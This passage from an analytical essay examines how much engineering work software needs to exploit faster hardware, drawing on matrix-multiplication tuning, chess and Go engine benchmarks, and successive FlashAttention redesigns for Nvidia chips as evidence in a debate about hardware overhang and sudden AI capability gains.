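| Compiler vectorisation | Which vector instructions the chip has | 0.70 | 1.9x | 30,272x | 23.5% |
| Hand-written vector code | How to use those instructions directly | 0.39 | 1.8x | 53,292x | 41.7% |

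Python is slow because its interpreter has to interpret each statement every time that statement runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into the chip's own instructions in advance.

Reordering the loops doesn't change the arithmetic. The machine stores each matrix row by row and fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. The original program read one matrix down its columns, so each number it needed was in a different block. The reordered program reads along the rows and uses every number in a block. With the worst order, the program took 3,057 seconds, about 17 times as long as with the best.

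Using all 18 cores made the job almost exactly 18 times faster, but only when Leiserson divided up the outermost loop. When he divided up the innermost loop instead, the job took 532 seconds, nearly ten times as long as on a single core. Each piece of work was so small that the cores spent most of their time coordinating.

Tiling computes the result in small squares instead of whole rows. Computing one row of 4,096 numbers requires about 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64 by 64 square, which has the same number of entries, requires only about 0.5 million because the program reuses the same data. Of the six square sizes Leiserson tried, 32 by 32 was fastest. Divide and conquer extends the idea by repeatedly splitting the matrices in half, so that some of the pieces fit each level of cache. His first attempt took 94 seconds, about fifty times as long as the tiled version, because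 the program kept splitting the matrices until the pieces were too small to justify the overhead.

Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers don't use the newest ones by default because many machines lack them. To get them, the programmer has to tell the compiler which chip to target and allow small differences in rounding. For the last version, Leiserson chose vector instructions by hand, rearranged the data in memory and tested many variants.

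The total speed-up of 53,292x overstates what programmers gain by adapting software to new hardware. The 18 cores and the vector instructions account for at most about 59x of it, or nearly six doublings. The remaining factor of about 900x came from replacing a slow language and fixing poor use of memory. Zelkowitz and colleagues warned that a poor original program inflates a speed-up in this way. Leiserson told his students not to expect such large gains elsewhere, and noted that not all code is so easy to run in parallel. Still, on this task, which suits parallel hardware unusually well, programmers who didn't adapt their software would miss a large speed-up, perhaps as much as 59x.

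Most of the work would carry over to a newer chip of the same kind. The reordered loops would still read memory in the right order, and the parallel loops could spread over more cores. A programmer would have to recompile the program, which takes minutes, and repeat the search for the best tile size. The hand-written vector code is the main part that would need rewriting. If the new chip's vector instructions handled twice as many numbers at once, recompiling the second-fastest version would at best cut its time from 0.70 to 0.35 seconds. The hand-written version, which was the fastest on the old chip, would still take 0.39 seconds, so it would be slower until somebody rewrote it.

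Moving to a graphics chip would take much more effort because its cores and memory are arranged differently. The programmer would have to redo the division of work, the tiling and the vector code. The principle of reusing nearby data would still apply, but the programmer could keep little of the code.

Leiserson did not report how long each step took, so the example gives no effort ratio. It does suggest diminishing returns, since the last four steps required the most knowledge of the hardware and together gained 7.7x. *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a press release about the *Science* paper from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), states more generally that speed-ups may be dramatic at first and then take a lot of effort for little gain, and that organisations may not learn what they will gain until they have invested much engineering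 time. Leiserson and colleagues called future gains "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

MIT still teaches the example in a newer version of the lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, where Chen (2025) tells students that software "must be adapted" to use modern hardware efficiently. Chen adds that growth in the supply of transistors has also slowed. Intel took five years, from 2014 to 2019, to make a manufacturing advance that had historically taken two. His evidence is about ordinary processors, however, and neural networks are easier to run in parallel than most of the software he has in mind.

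### The hardware lottery

Leiserson's programs all compute the same thing, so hardware affects only how fast they run. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that hardware also affects which ideas researchers pursue. She used "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

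Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections during training. But the processors of the time handled instructions one after another and moved data through a narrow channel to memory, so they were bad at large matrix multiplications. Some laboratories built parallel machines in the 1980s, but designed most of them for logic programming, the main approach to AI at the time. Neural networks became practical in the 2000s, when researchers began training them on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. According to Hooker, another group did the same task a year later with two such cores and four GPUs.

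This complicates the idea that hardware and software trade off smoothly, which AI Impacts had found plausible. Four GPUs could replace thousands of ordinary cores only because the algorithm consisted largely of matrix multiplication. They might have been almost useless for a logic program full of branching decisions. Idle AI chips are therefore more likely to suit a descendant of today's language models than the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

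Hooker also gave a case in which newer hardware made an idea harder to test. Capsule networks are an image-recognition design that researchers hoped would cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance fell sharply on GPUs and Google's AI chips because they relied on operations that had no fast implementation on those chips. Engineers could write new kernels, but they would have to do so before anyone knew whether the idea was worth the effort. Changing the chip is harder still. Hooker estimated that a new one typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

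Her history cannot establish how much hardware mattered. She acknowledged that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines, and neural networks in the 1980s also lacked the huge collections of labelled images that later researchers used. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

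*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to generative AI. Chip designers now optimise for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. That speeds up progress on transformers, but it might lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. If so, each generation of chips raises the cost of starting a new approach relative to continuing with the current one.

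### The reply that specialists do the work once for everyone

Almost nobody who multiplies matrices goes through Leiserson's nine steps. He also timed a version that calls Intel's Math Kernel Library, a set of routines Intel's engineers write for its chips. That version took 0.41 seconds, nearly as fast as his best. A programmer can therefore get a speed-up of more than 51,000x by knowing which library to use.

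Python programmers can also get fast code by calling a library. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer multiplied two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns with his own Python loops, which took over two minutes. A single call to NumPy, a free numerical library, took about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster. *Fast Multidimensional Matrix Multiplication on CPU from Scratch* (2022) explains that NumPy passes the work to highly optimised routines, some of which chip manufacturers write for their own processors. When a user buys a new computer and installs the matching library, an old Python program that relies on it speeds up without any changes.

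The engineering effort per program can be tiny. If a team spends 50 person-years writing a library for a new chip and 10,000 programs use it, each program's share is 0.005 person-years, or about one working day.

Specialists can also automate part of their work. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel, in a tutorial on fast numerical code, found that straightforward programs often run at least ten times slower than the best ones, and described program generators that make it easier to close the gap. Hooker also recommended auto-tuning software, which tries many settings on a new chip and keeps the fastest, as Leiserson did by hand for his tiles. She suggested specialised programming languages as well, in which programmers describe what to compute and leave the details of each chip to the compiler.

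The reply is strong for common operations on widely used chips. NVIDIA claims that expert versions of matrix multiplication exist for every type of processor, and a company that sells chips has good reason to make sure they do. The reply is much weaker for new operations, such as those in capsule networks. Even attention, the central operation of transformers, needed new kernels after transformers had become popular.

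Sharing also helps less when few organisations need the work. Only a handful of laboratories train the largest models, and they often use techniques that nobody else needs yet. If five of them split 50 person-years of work, each does ten, but if they keep their code secret, each has to do all 50. Somebody also has to rewrite the library for each new type of chip. But the argument about a sudden gain depends on whether the library exists when the AI needs it, because an AI that expands onto chips with good libraries can use work that specialists have already finished.

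### The questions that divide the three views

People who expect a sudden gain, people who think developers will use up the hardware first, and people who stress engineering agree on more than it seems. All of them can accept that copying a program onto identical chips is cheap and that some hardware gains require work. They differ mainly on four questions:

1. **How far does old software carry over to faster machines?** Yudkowsky's argument requires an unchanged program to gain at least a little from each doubling. Sutter's argument implies that a sequential program may gain almost nothing from added cores. Records of old programs running on newer machines could show which is closer to the truth for AI.

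2. **How much engineering does a new chip require?** If libraries and compilers do nearly everything, a lab can switch chips in days. If engineers have to rewrite the most important kernels for every generation, hardware can sit partly unused for months. Christiano's expectation that developers will use up each advantage early depends on their being able to do this work quickly.

3. **Does more computing power need new algorithms?** The same methods might keep improving as labs add hardware, or each large increase might require a new idea, in which case the work is research and much harder to schedule than a port.

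4. **Can AI do the work itself?** Performance engineers describe a world in which a few skilled people spend months testing variants. An AI that could do the same overnight would make their observations about difficulty compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast. But it would have to manage new chips and unfamiliar operations as well as problems that human specialists have already solved, and it would need time on the hardware to test its attempts.

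## What chess and Go programs gained from faster machines

Games are the easiest area in which to measure how well old software uses faster machines. Programs can play each other thousands of times to measure their strength exactly, and many old programs still run. AI Impacts proposed comparing versions of chess programs, and a few people have since done so.

### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with a rating named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. As *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains, he assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following a bell curve. The formula in common use today has a slightly different curve:

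expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50%. A player rated 70 points higher expects to score 60%. A rating lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

An average chess club player has a rating of about 1500. Beginners start at around 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating from a list of programs isn't strictly comparable with a human one.

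A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then judges the positions it reaches. Each extra ply, meaning one move by one player, multiplies the number of positions. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* cites an experiment in which an extra ply was worth about 200 Elo points. If an extra ply takes seven times as much computation (an invented figure), doubling the machine's speed adds about 0.36 of a ply, or 71 points. Chess programmers often quote 70 points per doubling.

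### Christiano's two matches

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. But each record is of a different program on the hardware of its day. Programmers were improving their software over the same decades, so the estimated gain from hardware includes any software improvement that kept pace with it. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gave software a larger role, estimating that gains from better algorithms across six fields were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

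Neither estimate shows how much of the hardware gain depended on someone rewriting the program. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that measured the last.

He proposed taking a leading engine from each of two periods. His examples were the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and a recent version of Stockfish, a free engine with a large community of developers. The engines would play two matches:

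1. The old engine runs on the hardware of its time. The tester slows the new engine down until the two are equal. Suppose this happens when the new engine has 1/a of the old hardware's computing power.
2. The new engine runs on modern hardware. The tester gives the old engine more and more computing power until the two are equal. Suppose this takes b times the power of the modern hardware.

If the new engine played as well on any machine as the old engine does on a machine k times as fast, a and b would both equal k. If b is larger than a, the new engine's advantage grows as machines get faster, and b/a measures how much of that advantage comes from adaptation. In Christiano's illustration, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, so a is 100. The old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new engine, so b is 10,000. Adaptation would then account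 for a factor of 100.

The ratio can exaggerate adaptation because hardly anyone tunes a modern engine for a 1995 computer. The engine may play worse there than it could, which would make *a* too low. Christiano therefore suggested using whichever modern engine plays best on very small computers. He also wanted testers to match the old machine's memory and to exclude knowledge that only large computers could have produced, such as tables of solved endgames.

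### A modern engine on slower machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong user called hippke had already tried something like the first match. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of its type, could search. It played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, which tied its results to known ratings. He then estimated which historical computers could have searched that many positions in a tournament game.

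Even at the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994, Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2850, about the same as that of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special chess chips. The author concluded that better algorithms had been worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, moved the date from 1994 to 1997. It used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings. Ordinary PC engines reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so Stockfish would still have reached it roughly ten years earlier.

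For the follow-up, he made Stockfish 8 play itself repeatedly, with one side getting half as much thinking time as the other. He halved the time twelve times in all. Grouping the results in threes gives:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,100 to 273,100 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
| 273,100 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
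| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

Over the whole range, 4,096 times as much computation added 1,399 points without any change to the program. According to this table, Stockfish needed to search fewer than 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, more than 2,000 times as many as Stockfish needed for a whole move.

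The usual figure of 70 points per doubling holds only in the middle of the range. At the top, the first halving lowered the rating by just 14 points. That result is uncertain because it comes from 100 games. Jouni's *SMP SF Formula* quotes a longer match in which the margin of error was 14 points after 1,000 games, and the margin after 100 games would be about three times as wide. But the drops at all four of the top steps were small, and other people's experiments had also shown gains shrinking at high speeds.

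Christiano wondered whether the gains shrink because of chess itself or because of where Stockfish's developers put their effort. Strong engines draw more of their games, which leaves less room for a faster machine to win. But developers also test most changes in very fast games, so the program may be poorly tuned for long ones. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that at about one million. If poor tuning explains Stockfish's weakness at high speeds, more work on adapting it would recover some of the lost gain.

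Memory is another weakness of these experiments. Engines store positions they have already examined to avoid searching them again. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, the author said he had given Stockfish 1 GB, which was almost unheard of on a 486. He later found that memory made only a few points' difference to Stockfish. One commenter on Christiano's proposal disagreed, arguing that modern engines depend on large tables and that adaptation to bigger memories explains much of their progress. The author also thought that rewriting Stockfish for the old processors might make it a few times faster.

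Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, provided better evidence of software adapting to faster hardware. It reached an Elo rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much computing power to reach that level. On faster machines, Leela gained slightly more from extra computing power than Stockfish did. Its designers had produced software that suits fast computers but performs somewhat worse on slow ones.

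### Old engines on modern machines

A modern engine whose play weakens only gradually on slower hardware may still owe much of its strength to adaptation to faster hardware. Testing this requires running an old engine on a new machine. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke chose Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, because Fritz versions from before 2001 could not communicate with current testing software. Rebel lost all 1,000 games of an overnight match against a 2021 version of Stockfish.

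Rebel lost all 1,000 games on the modern machine, so its rating there can't be measured directly, only estimated. Rating lists put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13. The standard formula gives about one draw in 333 games at that gap, but the author calculated one in 2,199. If the modern machine had added 400 points to Rebel's rating, it should have drawn about 30 of the 1,000 games. It drew none, which suggests that it gained less than 400 points, although the formula may not work for such large differences, and Rebel had to play through an adaptor that used up some of its time.

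A good home processor ran the chess program Stockfish about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013. With eight times the computing power, version 3, from 2013, gained 189 rating points, or 63 per doubling. It needed about 32 times the computing power to match version 13, from 2021.

Faster hardware explains 30% or 50% of Stockfish's progress, depending on the rating list. Stockfish's developers, who test new versions against old ones, put the gap between the old and new versions at 631 points, which gives the 30% figure. A list that includes many other engines puts the gap at 379, which gives 50%. The figures are also not very consistent, since a factor of 32 is five doublings, and five gains of 63 points add up to only 315. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so longer games might give a different answer.

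In a comment before these tests, hippke estimated that Stockfish had gained 700 points from software over eight years and 375 from hardware, based on 400 times as much computing power and 70 points per doubling. But 400x is about 8.6 doublings, which would add 605 points, while a gain of 375 corresponds to about 40x. The corrected gain raises hardware's share of the progress from 35% to 46%. Using the eightfold increase in computing power that he later measured lowers the share to 23%.

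Other influences were smaller. According to hippke, opening books (lists of prepared first moves) matter little, and endgame tables add about 50 points, though the largest take up 140 terabytes. He left both out of his match between the two versions of Stockfish.

*The future of computer chess*, a discussion among chess programmers and enthusiasts including mclane, syzygy and jefk (2025), mentions a more lopsided match. Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, played a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware, each using one core. Fruit got 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily. If Fruit had gained 70 points from every doubling of thinking time, the extra time would have been worth about 700 points.

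The participants disagreed about what this proved. One argued that large memories and high speeds had made new techniques possible, so much of the apparent software progress was hardware progress. Another replied that this version of Stockfish, from before the engine adopted neural networks, would run well on a 2005 computer and beat every engine of that time. If so, most of its advantage came from better software and little from adaptation to bigger machines. But the same participant agreed that faster hardware had helped developers find the improvements by letting them test each change in many fast games.

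None of these experiments includes both of Christiano's matches with the same pair of engines, so they don't give a value for b/a. A factor of 100 to 1,000 in the first kind of match and more than 1,000 in the second would be consistent with some adaptation, but the comparisons involve different engines, years and amounts of memory, so dividing one factor by the other would mean little.

### Engines limited to one core

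Some old chess engines can use only one core of a modern processor. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, wanted to test two strong players' claim that engines had improved only because computers were faster. He planned to run Shredder 8, the best engine of 2004, on a four-core desktop against Komodo 8, then a new engine, on a smartphone. But Shredder 8 could use only one core, so he replaced it with Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 engine that could use all four.

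Komodo won four games and drew two, although the phone it ran on was about 50 times slower than the desktop. That score corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points. Six games are a small sample, and ChessBase, which published the test, sells Komodo. A reader also questioned whether software from 2006 could use a 2014 processor efficiently. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that chess programs improved only because of faster hardware.

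In a 1,000-game match that Jouni quotes, Stockfish running on eight threads, which let it use several cores at once, played Stockfish running on one. The eight-thread version won 476 games, drew 521 and lost 3, a lead of 179 Elo points, or about 60 per doubling of threads. To get that gain, programmers had to stop the cores from wasting time on the same positions. According to hippke, almost all engines before about 1996 either could not use several processors or did so very inefficiently.

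### Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs had a more serious problem because they could not feasibly search every line even a few moves ahead. After each player has made one move, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), most early programs used hand-written rules to pick a short list of promising moves, then searched only those. If the rules left out the best move, the program could not find it even on a faster processor. Some of the strongest programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster processors.

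A few researchers tried a different approach, called Monte Carlo evaluation, which plays out a position many times with random moves and counts the wins. A program of this kind in the early 1990s played reasonable moves without any Go knowledge, but the hand-written programs beat it, and little happened for ten years. In 2006, researchers combined random games with a new kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

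1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves found so far.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Play a random game from there to the end.
4. Record the result for every move on the path from the start.

To choose which move to follow, a common version of the method calculates a score for each one:

score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulated games that used the move, w is how many of those games were wins, N is the total number of games from that position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 games, move A has won 48 out of 80 and move B has won 10 out of 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next because B has been tried in fewer games. If B keeps losing, its score drops and the program returns to A.

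Extra time improves play in two ways. The program can play more games, which makes the win rates more accurate. For a move that wins half its games, the typical error falls from 5 percentage points after 100 games to 0.5 after 10,000. The tree also grows deeper along the best lines. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) contrasts this uneven tree with the older search method used in chess, which looks equally far ahead along every line. The program benefits from a faster machine without programmers changing anything.

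The change was quick. MoGo, one of the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, was the first program to reach master level on a small 9×9 board (Gelly and Silver, 2011, *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*). A year later, *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reported that such programs were starting to challenge top professionals.

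Go programs could use faster hardware, but they also needed more knowledge of the game to reach professional level. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that pure Monte Carlo programs gained too little strength from each increase in computing power to reach that level on large boards in the foreseeable future. AlphaGo, which beat a professional in 2015, got the knowledge it needed from neural networks. According to a commenter on Christiano's proposal, KataGo, a later program of this type, plays at a strong amateur level on a single core even when it evaluates only one line per move, and older programs cannot match it even when they run on large computing clusters. This comparison overstates the contribution of software, because KataGo's developers had to train its network on much more hardware than a single core.

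Even AlphaGo used extra machines poorly. According to *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020), the version running on many machines had about 150 times the resources of the single-machine version but won only 77% of their games, a lead of about 210 Elo points, or 29 per doubling of resources. This was probably because one machine held the whole search tree while the others only evaluated positions. The paper's own program divided the tree among 256 cores and did as well as a single core given 256 times as long. That program designed molecules, so the result may not carry over to Go, but it suggests that reorganising a program can recover much of the gain from parallel hardware.

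### What this means for the effort ratio

The effort ratio is close to zero for a chess engine moving to a faster processor of the same kind. The engine searches until its time runs out, so a faster processor automatically makes it search deeper. This supports premise 3 of the argument for a sudden gain, but only for programs that can already use extra time. The gain may be as small as 20 points per doubling of speed if the engine already runs on fast hardware.

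Making an engine run on several cores takes real work, but the same work can cover many doublings in the number of cores. Suppose writing a parallel search takes 10% of the effort of creating the engine and lets it use 16 cores instead of one. That is four doublings, so the effort ratio is 2.5% per doubling.

Adapting Go programs to faster hardware meant replacing their main algorithm, which could take as much work as writing a new program. A count of person-years also leaves out the delay. More than a decade passed between the first Monte Carlo experiments and the breakthrough, and during that time many Go programs could not benefit from better hardware. Afterwards, further doublings in computing power required little new work. An average effort ratio for the whole period would obscure both the long wait and the easy gains that followed.

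These ratios are all rough because nobody seems to have recorded the hours worked. Christiano offered a smaller prize for a plausible estimate of the total investment in chess engine research. That estimate would give the effort spent creating the engines, but not how much of the later work went into adapting them to faster hardware.

Chess and Go may also make adapting to faster hardware look easier than it is for general AI. Their rules never change, and every game ends with an exact score, so Stockfish's developers can test a change with thousands of short games. Labs have no comparable test for whether a model has become better at science. Chess programmers have also had decades to remove obstacles to using faster machines.

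One commenter objected to using chess as a guide because its long, smooth record of progress is unusual. The commenter argued that people who choose a field because its progress is easy to measure may miss fields where one new algorithm suddenly makes an impossible task easy. Christiano replied that machine learning also seems to advance through many small tricks, and that he would gladly pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers. He said he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about.

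Games could make extra hardware look less useful than it would be elsewhere, for at least one reason. Nobody can play better than perfectly, so searching further must eventually stop helping. Scientific research has no known limit of this kind, so the flattening of Stockfish's curve at high speeds is weak evidence that a general AI would stop gaining from more computing power.

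## What a new generation of AI chips costs in engineering

A chess engine searches deeper on a faster processor of the same kind without any changes to its code. Neural networks often gain less from a new AI chip, because each generation speeds up some parts of the chip much more than others. Engineers then have to rearrange the program around the parts that improved less.

### Why a faster chip can sit idle

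A chip can only do arithmetic on data that has arrived from memory. According to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

989 trillion / 3.35 trillion = about 295 operations per byte

A program has to do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches from memory to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. A language model writing a reply to a single user does only about one, because the chip reads every number in the model for each token and uses each two-byte number in one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are therefore busy at most about 0.3% of the time. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not finish the reply any sooner.

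Operators improve on this by answering many users at once, so the chip reads each number once and uses it for everyone. With 64 users, the limit rises to about 22%. But storing the context of every conversation uses up the chip's memory, and large groups make each user wait longer.

The problem has grown because arithmetic has sped up faster than memory. The A100, Nvidia's chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second and reads up to 2 trillion bytes a second, so a program needs to do only 156 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. The H100 does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but reads memory only about 1.7 times as fast. A program that does 200 operations per byte could keep the A100's arithmetic units busy, but it leaves the H100's idle about a third of the time.

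Google's chips have changed in the same way. From the TPU v5e to the TPU v6e, arithmetic speed rose 4.7-fold while memory speed only doubled, according to a table in *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (Nourai and Bastani, 2026). Chips from Groq and Cerebras avoid the problem by keeping data in very fast memory on the chip. They need fewer than ten operations per byte, but this memory holds little data.

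### Attention on three generations of Nvidia chips

Attention is the operation a transformer uses to relate each token to the others. The chip first computes a score for every pair of tokens. It then applies softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Finally, it uses the weights to average information from all the tokens. The first and last steps are matrix multiplications. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

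Standard attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back. Each of these four steps moves two bytes per pair of tokens, or 8 bytes in total. The matrix multiplications typically take 512 operations per pair, which is 64 operations per byte, but even the A100 needs 156 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

*FlashAttention* (2022) argued that earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention mainly by reducing arithmetic and had tended to ignore the time spent moving data. Its method computes the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, much as Leiserson did for matrix multiplication, and never writes out the whole table. The softmax makes this harder because the program cannot calculate the final weights until it has processed the whole row. It therefore keeps a running total and corrects its earlier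 results as new tiles arrive. The method gives the same answer as the standard one, but the program ran two to four times as fast as well-tuned alternatives.

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that this first version reached only 25% to 40% of the A100's peak, while good matrix-multiplication kernels reached 80% to 90%. The A100 does ordinary arithmetic 16 times more slowly than matrix arithmetic, so Dao removed some of the corrections. The first version also gave each processor block one text and one attention head, which is one of several copies of the operation that run side by side. Two long texts with 16 heads each would therefore have occupied only 32 of the A100's 108 blocks. The second version divided each text among several blocks and reduced the exchange of partial results within each block. It was about twice as fast as the first and reached 50% to 73% of peak.

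Dao then ran the same program on an H100 without adapting it. It reached 335 trillion operations a second, compared with 230 trillion on the A100. That is a gain of about 1.5x from a chip with 3.2 times the peak speed, or roughly 1.25x for each doubling of peak speed. The true gain was probably somewhat larger, because the H100 test included the backward pass (the part of training that works out how to adjust the model), which runs less efficiently than the forward pass measured on the A100.

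The H100 introduced hardware that loads data and multiplies matrices while the rest of the chip does other work. Dao's program did not use this feature. It alternated between multiplying matrices and computing the softmax, waiting for each step to finish before starting the next. On the H100, the softmax's exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications, so a program that alternates between them leaves the matrix units idle for about a third of the time.

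Shah and colleagues reorganised the program so that one group of threads computes exponentials while another multiplies matrices, then the groups swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With other changes, the new version reached up to 740 trillion, or 75% of the H100's peak. The H100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but to use this, they had to rearrange the data in memory and add steps to limit rounding errors. The 8-bit version reached nearly 1,200 trillion operations a second, about 1.6 times the 16-bit figure.

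Nvidia's next chip, the B200, more than doubled the H100's matrix speed, but each processor block computes exponentials and reads its fast local memory at the same rate as before. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for one tile of attention, the B200 needs 1,024 clock cycles for the matrix multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials. At the H100's rate, the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles. For a program that does the two steps in turn, doubling the matrix speed would therefore cut the total from 3,072 cycles to 2,048, a gain of 1.5x, as Amdahl's law predicts.

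Zadouri and colleagues overlapped the two kinds of work again, but they also had to find a faster way to compute exponentials. They moved 10% to 25% of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate the function with a polynomial. The approximation is about 600 times less accurate than the dedicated hardware, but the difference almost disappears when the program rounds the result to 16 bits. They also skipped small corrections to earlier tiles.

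Moving data through the fast local memory was the bottleneck in the backward pass instead, taking 3,328 cycles per tile compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications. The B200 has a new mode in which two processor blocks share some of their data, and using it reduced the data movement time to 2,688 cycles.

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations a second | Earlier version on this chip | Redesigned version |
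|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | Version 1: 25–40% of peak | Version 2: 50–73% |
| H100 | 989 | Version 2: 35% | Version 3: up to 75% |
| B200 | 2,250 | Version 3: does not run | Version 4: up to 71% |

Version 3 does not run on the B200 because Nvidia dropped the H100's matrix instructions. Version 2, which uses older instructions, still does.

Attention reached a best speed of 230 trillion operations a second on the A100, 740 trillion on the H100 and 1,613 trillion on the B200. These gains of 3.2 times and then 2.2 times almost exactly matched the increases in the chips' peak speeds. Engineers had to redesign the program for each new chip to get nearly all of the hardware gain.

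### How long the redesigns took

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) say in *Kevin* that it took two years to get an efficient version of FlashAttention for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and systems began shipping that October. Version 3 of FlashAttention appeared in July 2024, 28 months after the announcement and 21 months after the first shipments, so two years is about right for this program.

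The port took only part of that time. Dao was still improving the A100 version until July 2023, when he named tuning for the H100 as the "immediate next step". Version 3 followed a year later. Before version 3 came out, Nvidia's library for neural networks, cuDNN, had started using the H100's new instructions. Labs that used cuDNN did not have to wait the full two years, and those that used version 2 still got about a third of the chip's peak speed.

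The delay was shorter for the B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024. The developers wrote in a blog post, *FlashAttention-4*, that they had first released the code for version 4 eight months earlier. If the post came out with the paper of the same name, in March 2026, the code was available by about July 2025, 16 months after the announcement and less than a year after Nvidia began shipping the chip in quantity.

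The A100 had been on the market for three years before FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of the chip's peak throughput. This was the longest of the three delays, but it happened because researchers had not yet worked out a good way to compute attention on the chip, not because existing code had to be ported.

### From a first working version to the last share of speed

Engineers can get an attention kernel running on a new chip much sooner than they can get it running at full speed. Zadouri and colleagues compared version 4 with a kernel written in Triton, a programming language that lets engineers write kernels without controlling every detail of the chip. Although the Triton kernel used the B200's new instructions, version 4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast in the forward pass.

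Specialists had already closed much of that gap. When the code for version 4 came out, it was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the cuDNN release available at the time. Nvidia later worked with version 4's developers to add many of their techniques to cuDNN, and newer cuDNN releases are about as fast as version 4. People who use cuDNN got that improvement on the same chips by installing an update.

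Later gains on the B200 have been smaller. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) averaged a 7.3% improvement over version 4 across 24 tests. It was 13% faster in one type of forward pass but 1.5% slower in the type that language models use when each token may depend only on earlier ones. *AVO* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to improve kernels, says that making version 4 faster takes deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and measurement.

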